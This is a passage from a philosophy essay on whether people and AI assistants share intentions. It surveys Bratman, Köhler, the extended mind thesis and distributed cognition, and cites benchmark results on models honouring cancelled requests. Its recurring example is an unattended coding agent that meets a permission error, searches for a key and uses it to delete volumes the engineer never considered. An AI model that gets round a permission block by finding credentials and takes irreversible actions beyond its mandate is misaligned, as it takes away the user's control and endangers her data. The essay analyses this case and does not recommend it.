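Wei and colleagues also gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise and any change to it. With the ledger alone, Qwen3.5-9B carried out only 6% of the tasks that Alice or her delegate had cancelled, down from 67%, but all five models often recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel. The ledger and the policy together raised GPT-6 Luna's share of correct episodes from 49% to 83%. So a good part of what looks like a lack of commitment is poor record-keeping or ignorance of an unstated rule. The chats were scripted, and most runs had extended reasoning switched off. When the researchers switched it on for two of the smaller models, those models carried out fewer cancelled tasks but gave way more often to people with no right to cancel.

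None of this applies to the user's half of the condition. The engineer could have called off the clear-up at any moment by closing the session. Nobody would think that she needed the agent's agreement or that it could rebuke her as Sue rebukes Jack, so any commitment here binds only the agent.

### Testing the other conditions

Bratman limits his account to what he calls "modest sociality", in which a few people act together and none has authority over another. A user, however, has authority over an AI assistant. The user can change the goal, overrule a step or end the session. The assistant can refuse a request, but it cannot give the user orders. Strictly, then, Bratman's account does not cover them, and whether they can share an intention remains open.

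*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) describes how Scott Shapiro would extend the account to bosses and subordinates. The person in authority intends the subordinate to adopt her orders as subplans and to revise any plans that conflict with them. The subordinate intends to do so, and both know this. Authority changes how their plans come to mesh, but each must still intend that the two of them do the thing.

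Even this version fits delegation poorly. A subordinate can adopt orders as subplans only if someone gives orders, and the engineer gave none about keys or volumes. The agent wrote nearly all the subplans, even though she had all the authority.

In the next table, "met" means that assistants do what the condition requires. "Imitated" means that they behave as if they met it, but the condition also requires something behind the behaviour, such as an intention or a reason, and nobody has established that assistants have it. "Absent" means that assistants don't even show the behaviour, or that the theory rules them out.

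| Theory | Condition | Current assistants | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Each intends that the two of them do it | Imitated | Assistants state the user's goal and work towards it, but they could do the same while aiming only to finish their own task |
| Bratman | Each intends to act by way of the other's intention | Imitated | Assistants ask for decisions and approval, though an agent may also work around a refusal |
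| Bratman | Each intends that their subplans mesh | Imitated | Assistants revise a plan when the user objects, but they cannot allow for plans they know nothing about |
| Bratman | Each responds to the other while acting | Met in a live session, absent in an unattended run | A user who has gone home is not responding to anything |
| Bratman | Each keeps the intention only while the other does | Met by some models, on the assistant's side | GPT-6.1 Sol never did a task that the requester had cancelled outright, whereas Qwen3.5-9B usually did |
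| Bratman | All of this is common knowledge | Imitated | Both can refer to the same conversation, but the user cannot tell whether the assistant has an intention for her to know about |
| Gilbert | Each openly expresses readiness | Imitated | Assistants readily say that they will do things, including things they cannot do |
| Gilbert | Neither can cancel alone | Absent | The user can cancel at will |
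| Searle | Each has a primitive we-intention | Absent | Searle holds that only biological creatures have such intentions |
| Tuomela | All act on a group reason | Imitated | An assistant can cite the user's reason if she has given it |
| Pacherie | Each asks what is best for "us" | Imitated | An assistant can write out such reasoning, but it has no obvious interests of its own to set aside |

"Imitated" appears so often because it is still an open question whether assistants have intentions. If they do, most of Bratman's conditions could change to "met" in a live session. An engineer and an agent who spend an afternoon redesigning a database and correcting each other's suggestions would then come close to sharing an intention in his sense, except that she would have authority over the agent.

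The unattended run would still not qualify, because the engineer and the agent were not responding to each other once she had gone home. It was not even prepackaged cooperation, because they had never worked out a plan together. The permission error was the agent's only sign that its plan might conflict with somebody else's. If it had intended their plans to mesh, it would have had good reason to stop and leave her a question, but it looked for a key instead.

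### Collaborators or instruments?

Perhaps people and machines can collaborate in some looser sense. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argued that people already do so with self-driving cars and military robots. Nyholm first ranked kinds of agency. The simplest agent pursues a goal in a way that fits its surroundings. At the second level, an agent also follows rules, and at the third, it does so under a supervisor who can stop it or take over. The highest level is responsible agency, which includes understanding criticism and being able to defend one's conduct or change it. Nyholm placed self-driving cars at the third level.

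Nyholm compared two children to show that supervised agents can be collaborators. One is engaged in its own activity, playing with toys while its parents watch. The other rakes leaves because a parent told it to, and the parent watches to make sure it does the job properly. This second child and the parent are collaborating, even if the child does most of the work, because the child serves a goal that the parent set and supervises. A self-driving car is like the child raking leaves because the passenger chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers set the rules, and somebody can always take over or change the software.

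Nyholm also noticed that a car can have more than one human collaborator. The traveller chooses the goal, and the company that builds and updates the car determines how the car pursues it. A coding agent likewise takes its goal from the engineer and many of its habits from the developer that trained it.

Köhler grants that such machines are agents and that people supervise them, but denies that this makes them collaborators. Doing something together requires a shared intention. Machines cannot have one if Gilbert is right, because only a being that can have obligations can be party to a joint commitment, or if Searle is right, because they are not alive. Bratman's account offers Nyholm the best chance, but Köhler argues that supervised driving doesn't satisfy even its first condition. The car can do its job perfectly well if it intends to drive to an address and the passenger intends to use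 it to get home, without either intending that *they* drive there.

Köhler proposes that people use such machines as instruments, as they use horses to travel and dogs to find drugs. An instrument can be an agent. An attack dog decides when to bite, but whoever sends it out and whoever trained it are both responsible for the risk. It would make no moral difference if the handler instead used an unpredictable machine that was equally likely to hurt a bystander. Köhler also applies this to Nyholm's example of an adult who robs a bank with a child holding the gun, arguing that the adult is responsible because he is using the child.

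Köhler is convincing about the car, but the argument shows only that supervision is not enough for collaboration. Köhler leaves open whether some machine could meet Bratman's conditions. The further claim that most machines won't meet them depends on the observation that machines can be useful without doing so. This is less clear when a person and an assistant divide work between them.

Suppose the engineer stays at her desk and says she will label the volumes still in use while the agent deletes the unlabelled ones. She leaves to take a phone call when she is halfway down the list. An agent that aims only to delete unlabelled volumes carries on, and deletes some that she had not reached. An agent that intends the two of them to clear up the environment has a reason to notice that she has stopped labelling, and to wait, ask her or check the remaining volumes itself. The second agent would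 be much more useful. An investigator could test which kind of agent the company has by staging the phone call in a copy of the test environment, though an agent might also wait only because it had instructions to be careful.

### Between a tool and a partner

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, suggest that some dealings with AI systems may be neither mere tool use nor properly social, and that future language models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions. The analogy is again with an adult and a child, who can do things together although the adult brings most of the understanding.

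According to Strasser's 2024 talk *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, a junior participant would need minimal agency and the ability to coordinate. Coordination involves anticipating what the other will do, exchanging social information and having some sense of commitment. The participants need not have these abilities equally, and in the most minimal case only the human has any sense of commitment.

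That last concession makes the position easier to defend, but it gives up much of what "shared" implies. If only the engineer is committed to their clearing up the environment, the action may be joint, but the commitment behind it is hers. Strasser and Wilby themselves accept Bratman's point that both parties must intend the end. They say two people are not making hollandaise together if one of them is whisking at gunpoint. An assistant isn't acting under threat, but it must still have the sauce as an end in some sense to be a participant rather than a tool.

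Asarnow describes another way to act jointly without a shared intention. Small children and some animals pursue goals but lack Bratman's long-term plans, and Asarnow argues that some agents without such plans can still act together in the full sense, though not over long periods. The capacities that make this possible include an understanding of other minds and a "taste for sociality". A coding agent has nearly the opposite profile. It can write and follow an elaborate plan for hours, but the engineer's log contains no evidence that it would rather do the job with her than without her.

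Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, divide the ground into four kinds of interaction:

| Kind | Shared goal? | Did people anticipate everything the machine might do? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Either | A virus scanner that pauses when the user needs the computer's memory |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by the human | Yes | A care robot that follows its program |
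| Cooperation | Yes, set by the human | No | A planetary rover that finds a route its makers cannot at first explain |
| Social partnership | Not the deciding question | Not the deciding question | Two people who can treat each other as ends and not only as means |

They count collaboration and cooperation as weak forms of partnership, and even as joint action in a thin sense, but they require consciousness for social partnership. They observe that engineers who want robots to act jointly with people nearly always borrow Bratman's account, because a program can represent a partner's goals and plans. They doubt that anyone could program Searle's we-intentions, which they think differ from ordinary intentions in how they feel to the person who has them. On their view, a promise from something that feels nothing would only look like a commitment.

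They are not quite consistent about commitments. At one point they write that collaboration with machines lacks joint commitments, and at another that it needs them and that software could model them. The office chats support the second statement as far as outward conduct goes. The models had lacked a record of their promises and a rule about who could cancel them, and text supplied both. No such experiment could settle whether anything felt bound by the promise.

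Strasser objects in general to adding categories between tool and partner. A third category creates two new borders, each with its own unclear cases, so she prefers a scale. The example of the engineer's agent supports her objection. The night's work counts as cooperation by Schmidt and Loidolt's definition because the engineer set a goal and nobody had anticipated the use of the key. But the afternoon spent redesigning the database also counts, even though it differs from the night's work in nearly everything that Bratman cared about.

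### What still holds for agents that plan, ask and refuse

Most of this dispute took place between 2017 and 2023 and largely concerned cars, robots and early chatbots. One of its premises, that people supply the goals, still holds. A coding agent may set itself many smaller tasks, but it starts because someone gave it a goal, such as clearing up a test environment. Nyholm's point that the agent serves someone else's goal therefore still holds too.

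The supervisor is harder to identify when an AI assistant works overnight. The parent in Nyholm's garden example watches the child and steps in, but an engineer who reads the log the next morning does neither, and a developer who updates the model weeks later is even further removed from the work. Nyholm did count such updates as supervision, and restricted the argument to machines that people can control at least indirectly. But a supervisor who acts only afterward can do little to make that night's work a collaboration.

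Nyholm also assumed that a machine could not discuss the reasons for what it does, which is no longer entirely true. In one episode reproduced by Wei and colleagues, a colleague called Bob tells GPT-6.1 Sol not to book Alice's room. The model asks Alice, learns that she still needs it, tells Bob and makes the booking. It is following a written policy, as many people are when they say no to a colleague. Nyholm reserved some of this conduct for the highest level of agency. Without the policy, however, the same model usually gave in, and it still cannot take the blame if it books the wrong room.

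Strasser and Wilby relied on the idea that a machine can sensibly be treated as having beliefs and aims only within the domain it was designed for. This fits a chess computer, but a general assistant that books rooms, deploys software and emails reports in the same chat has no such obvious boundary. Hardly anything people do with these assistants still counts as collaboration in Schmidt and Loidolt's sense either, because no programmer has anticipated everything the assistant might do. General assistants don't undermine their requirement that a full partner be conscious, since a system might plan, ask and refuse without feeling anything.

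Köhler compares AI systems with animals, but an assistant that can explain its plan beforehand and point out that an order makes no sense is an unusual instrument, since a dog can do neither. Köhler also thought that people have much more control over an AI system than over an animal, and should therefore meet stricter standards of care. But an engineer whose agent can search for keys all night may have less control than a handler with a dog on a lead, unless she or her company first narrows the agent's permissions.

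## Can the assistant be part of the person's own mind, so that the intention stays with the person?

Köhler assumed that an AI system is as separate from its user as a dog on a lead is from its handler. Some philosophers would question this. According to the extended mind thesis, things outside the body can be part of a person's mental states or processes. If the coding agent were part of the engineer's mind, she would have no second party to share an intention with, and the steps it chose might be steps she intended.

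### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to count only the mental rotation as thinking. Under their rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, if part of the world does something that we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

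In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They reject the reply that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, because it would add a step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does. They find that step as pointless as explaining Inga's trip by her beliefs about her own memory.

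They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. Constant availability: the notebook is always there, and he rarely acts without it when it is relevant.
2. Easy access: he can find the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads without questioning it.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

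They are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs through subliminal perception. They also think the internet would probably fail several of the criteria, except for someone unusually trusting and reliant on computers.

The engineer might use three kinds of AI assistant: a tool that completes her lines of code, a general assistant that has kept notes on her work for years, and the agent she left running overnight.

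| Condition | Autocomplete tool | Long-used assistant with memory | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Met while she is writing code | Mostly met, apart from outages | Not met: she has gone home and consults nothing |
| Easy access | Met: suggestions appear as she types | Met: she only has to ask | Not met: she reads the log after the event |
| Automatic endorsement | Met if she accepts suggestions without checking | Met for facts such as appointments, less so for advice | Not met: she saw nothing that she could endorse |
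| Past endorsement | Usually not met: the suggestion is new | Met for what she told it, not for what it inferred | Not met: she never considered the key or the volume |

The assistant with memory comes closest to Otto's notebook. If she once told it which volumes hold live data, and checks with it whenever she needs to know, Clark and Chalmers could say that she believes those volumes hold live data even when she can't recite the list.

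Automatic endorsement causes trouble for the other uses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies it as the main way teams of people and AI systems fail, and concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". An assistant therefore becomes part of the mind of an engineer who accepts its suggestions carelessly, but not of one who checks them all. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Clark, in his recent work on generative AI, holds that AI systems can in principle extend a person's thinking, but calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning care about which mental work people let them take over. Otto can combine care with automatic endorsement, because he can choose what to write down and rely on it afterwards. This is harder with an assistant that keeps producing new material to check.

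### From belief to intention

Otto's notebook stores a belief, but he wants to see the exhibition and decides to go without the notebook's help. Suppose he also writes "Museum on Thursday", forgets the plan, and goes that day after reading the entry. The entry has done much of what an intention does on Bratman's account, since it settled what Otto would do on Thursday and would have kept him from arranging something else. The notebook therefore seems to have stored his intention.

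But Otto made the decision himself. People can pick up beliefs without noticing, so a belief may not require past endorsement. It is much harder to see how someone could be committed to a step that she never considered and that none of her decisions cover. Clark and Chalmers briefly suggest that a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires. If the customer nods and the waiter brings the usual, the customer intended to order it. But when the waiter brings a new dish because he is sure the customer will love it, the customer has not ordered that dish, even if the guess is a good one. The agent's use of the key is more like bringing the new dish.

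A stored intention must also change when the person changes their mind. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), imagine someone who goes on a diet while an assistant that has learned their old habits keeps showing them takeaway offers and even has a pizza delivered. The person once wanted pizza, but the delivery does not carry out any intention they still have.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) makes the bolder proposal that an assistant running in the background of someone's scheduling and messages becomes part of their cognition when user and assistant are causally coupled and adapt to each other, and the assistant does the same job as a mental function. Anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism or identify something that such a system lacks. Doing the same job as an intention is demanding, because the assistant would have to drop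 plans when its user dropped them and respect her other commitments, including those she had never thought to mention.

### One extended person or two parties?

Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), distinguish two arrangements of a person, A, and an AI system, E. A[E] is the person extended by the system, and A+E is a collective made up of the two. What A[E] creates belongs to A alone, whereas A and E share the credit for what A+E creates.

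Their example is translation. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel has outsourced the job, so the program does not extend them. Someone who knows a little of both languages might instead work through the book with the program, leaving it the easy passages, translating the hard ones themselves and correcting its mistakes. In that case the program extends the person, and the result can be better than either could produce alone.

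Hernández-Orallo and Vold say it is crucial that E is not autonomous, meaning roughly that it doesn't perform tasks on its own. This matters because an extender contributes to how A thinks, so A has to be the one doing the task. If E can do the task without A, its work is no longer a stage in A's thinking. Their definition of an extender also requires that the benefit disappear when the person loses the device. A further test is to remove the person and see whether the work continues. The page stays half translated when the translator leaves the desk, but the agent kept deleting after the engineer went home.

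By this standard, she outsourced the night's work. The same agent could be part of A[E] on another day if it proposed one command at a time and she edited each before running it. A[E] therefore describes a way of using a product, and a session can change from extension to outsourcing when the user stops paying attention.

### Devices that raise or lower responsibility

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask how extenders affect their users' responsibility. An extender can affect how a person forms an intention, weighs reasons or carries out the intention. They take a moral agent to be someone who can choose freely, can use moral reasons to work out what to do, and is motivated and able to do it. Their cases are thought experiments, and most of the devices are not yet in use.

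In three of the cases, the device makes someone responsible who was not responsible before:

- Mari has a personality disorder so severe that she cannot choose freely when her emotions run high. A shirt that improves her impulse control lets her do so.
- Riku cannot read other people's emotions, so he cannot take them into account. A helmet that identifies them lets him do so.
- Lisa is depressed. She knows what she ought to do but cannot find the motivation to start, until a pump raises it.

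In three others, the device takes something away:

- Reko's scheduling assistant gradually takes over his decisions, until he no longer has full control of his choices.
- Jari's memory enhancer feeds him events that never happened, so he reasons from falsehoods.
- Sari hands difficult moral decisions to a device, and then loses the motivation to follow its advice because it doesn't feel like her own.

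Mari and Reko each use a device, but Telakivi and colleagues treat Mari and her shirt together as a moral agent, while they describe Reko as a moral agent whom the technology holds back. They defend this difference by separating the question of what makes up a thinking system from the question of what makes up an agent. An assistant could be part of someone's thinking system without being part of the agent who is responsible for the result.

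This is plausible, but it limits how much we can settle about blame by appealing to the extended mind. If a device is part of a person only when it supports her capacity to choose and deliberate, we can't establish that the assistant was part of the engineer's mind without first finding out how it affected her control and her grasp of the reasons. Those findings would already answer most of the question of whether she was responsible. In her case, the assistant neither helped nor distorted her thinking about the key, because she didn't think about it.

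### Accepting a suggestion

A notebook contains only what its owner has put in, so it is a poor model for a system that writes. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) therefore proposes "midtention", an idea between intention and extension. The term comes from *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024). Midtention occurs when something a system generates becomes part of what a person intentionally produces, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. The 2025 paper's opening example involves two people. A conference speaker is searching for a word to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing, a colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker takes it up as the word they wanted.

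An AI assistant can do the same with a promise. Suppose a colleague asks the engineer to review his code. She types "Happy to, I'll have it", and the assistant suggests "done by Thursday evening". She had not thought about a date before seeing the suggestion, but she accepts it with one keystroke and sends the message.

If she read the words, decided that Thursday would do and kept Wednesday afternoon free, she now intends to finish by Thursday. The date came from the assistant, but this matters no more than the speaker's getting the word "abstruse" from a colleague. If she sent the suggestion unread, assuming it said "done soon", she intended to reply but not to finish by Thursday. Her colleague can still fairly expect the review on Thursday, because he has her promise. The keystroke is the same in both cases, so the record of it cannot show which intention she had. Her calendar would be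 better evidence, because it could show whether she kept Wednesday afternoon free.

Some cases fall in between. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that people adopt suggestions because they were about to write the same thing, or would have with more time, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own words would be worse. An engineer who thinks a suggested Thursday deadline is too soon, but can't be bothered to change it, may form the intention to meet it only when she sees it approaching.

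Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe such exchanges by their depth and width. Depth is how finely the two contributions mix. Trading finished pieces, such as whole emails, counts as conversation, while midtention happens inside a piece the person is still producing. If the assistant had drafted the entire reply and the engineer had approved it with one keystroke, she would have come closer to adopting someone else's letter. Width is how much the system can draw on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. An assistant that knows her calendar is more likely to suggest a date she would have chosen anyway.

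The definition's weak point is the sense of authorship, which people can have for bad reasons. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine smart glasses that whisper the name of a wine to a hesitating diner because the producer has paid for the promotion. The diner may feel that this was the wine they wanted, but might have felt the same about two others on the list. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that a feeling of authorship does not make a choice authentic.

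The overnight deletion is not midtention even on a generous reading, because the agent never offered the key to the engineer for her to accept. If she read the log the next morning and thought she would have done the same, her approval would come too late to guide what the agent did.

### How far can a mind stretch?

The oldest objection to the extended mind is that coupling is not constitution, meaning that a thing can constantly affect someone's thinking without being part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces the dispute to the philosophers Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert. Rupert's supporters call cognition "embedded", meaning that it takes place in the head with help from outside.

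Clowes and colleagues argue that whether an AI system is a tool or part of its user's mind affects who is responsible. In their example, Janet, a recruitment consultant, relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is only a tool, attention shifts to its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and she seems responsible for them. The contrast is probably less sharp than this, because even if the system is a tool, Janet may be at fault for letting something she doesn't understand decide who gets a job. And if it is part of her mind, the developer still built the bias into it.

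A further worry is that the thesis counts too much as part of a person. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, supposes that Otto programs a robot with the contents of his notebook. If the notes are his beliefs wherever he keeps them, and beliefs can cause behaviour without passing through conscious thought, then what the robot does because of the notes is Otto's behaviour. This is very close to saying that the engineer herself used the key when an agent working from her instruction did. A defender of the thesis could avoid this result by requiring the notes to work through Otto's own conscious thoughts, but that would also exclude the unattended run.

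Gertler's other example is Elsa, who wants to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs. She gives a demon unrestricted control over her thoughts, mistaking it for a virtuous creature. The demon is always there, its messages need no decoding, and she cannot help accepting them. Her blanket permission arguably counts as past endorsement too. So the demon meets all four conditions, yet it looks like an outside force controlling her. An engineer who sets her agent to "always allow" gives a similar blanket permission, which is a poor reason to count each command the agent later runs as her own thought.

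In *Overextending the mind?* (2007), Gertler concludes that the mind consists only of conscious attitudes and experiences. This is too narrow for a theory of intention. Someone who plans to catch a train tomorrow still intends to catch it while she sleeps, and an intention that lasted only while she thought about it could not guide much planning.

The last objection is that only the human part of the pair is autonomous. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent because it does not produce or maintain itself, does not generate its own goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions with the world. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also call the user the only true agent in midtention. If only an autonomous agent can hold an intention, then the person alone holds it, even if the assistant that helps her is part of her mind.

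"Autonomy" has two meanings here, however. Hernández-Orallo and Vold exclude systems that can perform a task alone, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether a system sets its own goals. The engineer's agent could work all night by itself, but its goal came from her. It may therefore have been too independent to be part of her mind without counting as an agent with intentions of its own.

It may also matter who calls on the outside resource. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions with the help of passages from 58 of Clark's publications. They concluded that the passages do not extend the language model as the notebook extends Otto. One difficulty they raise is that Otto opens the notebook himself, while a separate app fetches the passages for the model. If this matters for people too, an assistant that the engineer chooses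 to consult is a better candidate for extension than a tool that interrupts her with suggestions, and an agent that looks for a key while she sleeps is a worse candidate than either.

### Lapses of memory and overnight updates

Suppose the engineer told an assistant she had long used in March that a volume held live data, and the assistant recorded this under the wrong volume. In June she asks it about the volume, gets the wrong answer and deletes the live volume herself. If the assistant is part of her memory, she has misremembered.

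People blame each other for lapses of memory mostly when a sensible person would have taken precautions, such as checking before doing something irreversible. The same standard seems right for the engineer. It is stricter for her in one respect, because she could have read the assistant's stored notes, and nobody can read a brain that way. But she could not have found the software fault that misfiled the note, and the company that makes the assistant perhaps could have. Treating the error as a lapse of memory therefore does not excuse the company.

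Companies might like the assistant to count as part of the user's mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold think that people whose minds are extended by AI would plausibly remain responsible for what they do, but they also expect manufacturers to use software licences to push responsibility onto users. They warn that where the rules forbid a fully autonomous system, employers may prefer a human extended by AI, because the human can take the blame.

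The comparison with memory fails when somebody else changes the assistant. In an example from Clowes and colleagues, an intruder alters Otto's notebook while he sleeps, and he sets off for the wrong address, on 43rd Street. Nobody would call this forgetfulness. An update can have a similar effect without malice. Suppose that for a year the engineer's agent has asked her before using any credential, and a version released overnight no longer asks. She would still be relying on a safeguard that had been removed.

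In a later paper, Vold and Hernández-Orallo compare modifying an AI extender to modifying the brain, and say that a manufacturer needs the user's informed consent for any update. Clowes and colleagues, who quote the paper, find this requirement hard to apply. A security fix may be urgent, an app may stop working if its user refuses an update, and leaving a known fault in place can also do harm. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* proposes that anyone who disrupts a person's reasoning environment owes a justification in proportion to what the disruption cuts off. This rule applies whether or not the assistant is part of the person's mind.

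Gertler describes a case in which somebody swaps Otto's notebook for an hour with one that has a false address for the museum. Gertler thinks that address was not there long enough to become Otto's belief, even by Clark and Chalmers's conditions. By the same reasoning, a changed assistant is not part of the engineer's mind on the morning after the update, however long she relied on the old version. If it uses a key that morning without asking, her excuse is better the less the company told her about the change.

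## Can the pair hold an intention that neither member holds?

Even if the agent was neither the engineer's partner nor part of her mind, the two of them might have formed a larger system that held the intention to delete the volume. People already say that a company intends to enter a market, or that a crew knows where its ship is, without asking which employee or sailor has the thought. Some of the best evidence that such talk could be literally true comes from research on distributed cognition, which studies thinking as the work of a system of people and artefacts.

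### A ship's position and a cockpit's speeds

The classic study is Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which examines how navigation teams bring large US Navy ships into harbour. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman 1996), a set of reviews of the book, describes a team of up to ten people who work out the ship's position about every three minutes. At a signal, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship take the compass bearings of three landmarks and report them over an intercom. A recorder writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship is inside the small triangle where the lines cross.

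The team works out the ship's position from bearings, and each step is trivial for the person who does it. A sailor at the ship's side knows a bearing but not where the ship is, and the plotter knows where it is only because other people took readings. Senior members may understand every job, but nobody is aware of everything going on at any moment. Even so, every member knows what the process is for.

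In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies the same method to landing an airliner. An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so as the plane slows down the crew must extend flaps and slats, movable surfaces that help the wings keep the plane up. The right speeds for doing this depend on the plane's weight. In a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, one pilot reads the weight from a display, opens a booklet of cards at the page for that weight and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with flaps and slats in, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps fully out. Each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, to the important speeds on the rim of an airspeed dial. When the plane slows down some minutes later, neither pilot has to recall those speeds, because the pilot who is flying can watch the needle approach a marker and call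 for the next flap setting.

Hutchins thinks the cockpit remembers the speeds, because the pilots create a record inside it that later guides what they do. He thinks it is a mistake to call the markers memory aids, since they give the pilots less to remember and don't improve their memories. A complete theory of human memory would leave out most of this process, so Hutchins takes the whole cockpit as the unit of analysis. This also makes the research easier, since an observer can see cards and markers but not the inside of a pilot's head.

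*Cognition in the Wild* gives another reason to study the whole system: how a group is organised affects how well it thinks. Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks and was surprised to find that more communication between them was not always better, which nobody could have learned by studying one network.

This method suits an engineer and a coding agent well because the interaction log records most of what passes between them. An investigator could trace events from her instruction through the agent's list of leftovers, the permission error and the key to the deletion command, without deciding what either of them believed.

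### From computing to intending

In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg separates the claim that a socio-technical system computes from the much more contentious claim that it has a form of agency. Hutchins makes both claims. He attributes perception, memory and confirmation bias to the navigation team, and he and James Hollan have written that goals may belong to institutions without belonging to any individual.

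His observations support the first claim far better than the second. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) calls distributed cognition "a perspective on all of cognition" and says no experiment could prove or disprove it because it makes no empirical claims. He applies it both to a single brain and to a community developing a language. Viewing the engineer and the agent this way therefore cannot show that they intended anything as a system.

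The most suggestive evidence is in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991), which describes a ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new division of labour. Nobody had planned all of it, and parts of it arose because each person adapted to what their own task seemed to need. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. If he is right, a team might also be able to hold an intention that none of its members holds.

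But groups often arrive at good solutions that nobody intended. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig discusses the paths that people wear into the grass between university buildings. Each walker wants a short, easy route, and worn grass is easier to walk on. Under the right conditions, the paths come close to the shortest network connecting all the buildings, which is hard to compute. Some researchers say that the group has solved this problem. Ludwig replies that this requires only several agents who bring about one outcome, and no further agent above them. The sailors' new division of labour may have been more deliberate than the paths, but one could give the same reply.

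The ship also had a goal before Hutchins came aboard. Blomberg cites the researchers Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who observe that distributed cognition seems to suit highly structured systems with an overall goal. Without such a goal, it is hard to interpret what the system does as solving a problem. On a navy ship everyone knows the goal, so the analyst can take it for granted. In the case of the deleted volume, the dispute is about whether the system had a goal beyond the engineer's.

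*The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004) accepts that research with the Hubble Telescope is the work of a distributed cognitive system, but attributes agency only to the people in it. On this view, whether to extend the notion of mind to the whole system is "not a straightforward factual question" but depends on which theory best serves the study of science. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott makes a similarly modest claim, that it is useful to describe a person using a computer as part of a new cognitive system. Restricting agency to the people is easy when the other component is a telescope, but when it is a coding agent that searches for a key, the restriction assumes that the agent has no intentions of its own, and that would need to be shown first.

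### A verdict that the members reject

List and Pettit argue for group agents differently, starting from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the engineer, her coding agent and a reviewing agent (a second AI agent that checks the first one's work) must decide whether to run a migration, a change to the structure of a live database. They agree that it should run if and only if it has been tested and the backup is valid.

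| | Has it been tested? | Is the backup valid? | Should it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Coding agent | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's row is consistent, but the majority's is not. By majority, the three accept that the migration has been tested and that the backup is valid, but reject the migration, which they had agreed to run in exactly these circumstances. They could vote only on whether to run the migration. It would not run, but the group could not give a coherent reason for stopping it. Or they could vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow. The migration would then run, although two of the three think it should not.

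The reviewing agent, at least, agrees with that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with three premises in which nobody agrees with the result. Three colleagues will take the train from the airport only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails a different test, so all three would vote against the train, yet a majority accepts each premise. The migration would be a similar case if it also required that nobody else was using the database, and only the reviewing agent doubted that.

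Pettit argues that a group which votes on premises can have a mind of its own. Its past judgements constrain its later ones, so it shows the consistency people expect of a single thinker, and nobody can infer its conclusions from those of its members. If the group accepts at noon that the backup is valid, it cannot reject another migration at one o'clock on the grounds that the same backup is invalid, unless something new has come up. The group's decision would also resemble an intention in Bratman's sense, but only because it constrains later judgements.

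The argument works less well for a pair, because a majority of two is both members. If both accept every premise, both also accept the conclusion, so majority voting can never commit a pair to something that neither accepts. Dividing up authority can still produce that result. Suppose the engineer has the last word on testing and the coding agent has the last word on backups. She is satisfied with the tests but doubts the backup, while the agent reports that the backup is valid but the tests are inadequate. Each alone would hold the migration back, but under their rule it goes ahead. This could easily go unnoticed, because people who divide up checks do not usually compare their overall conclusions.

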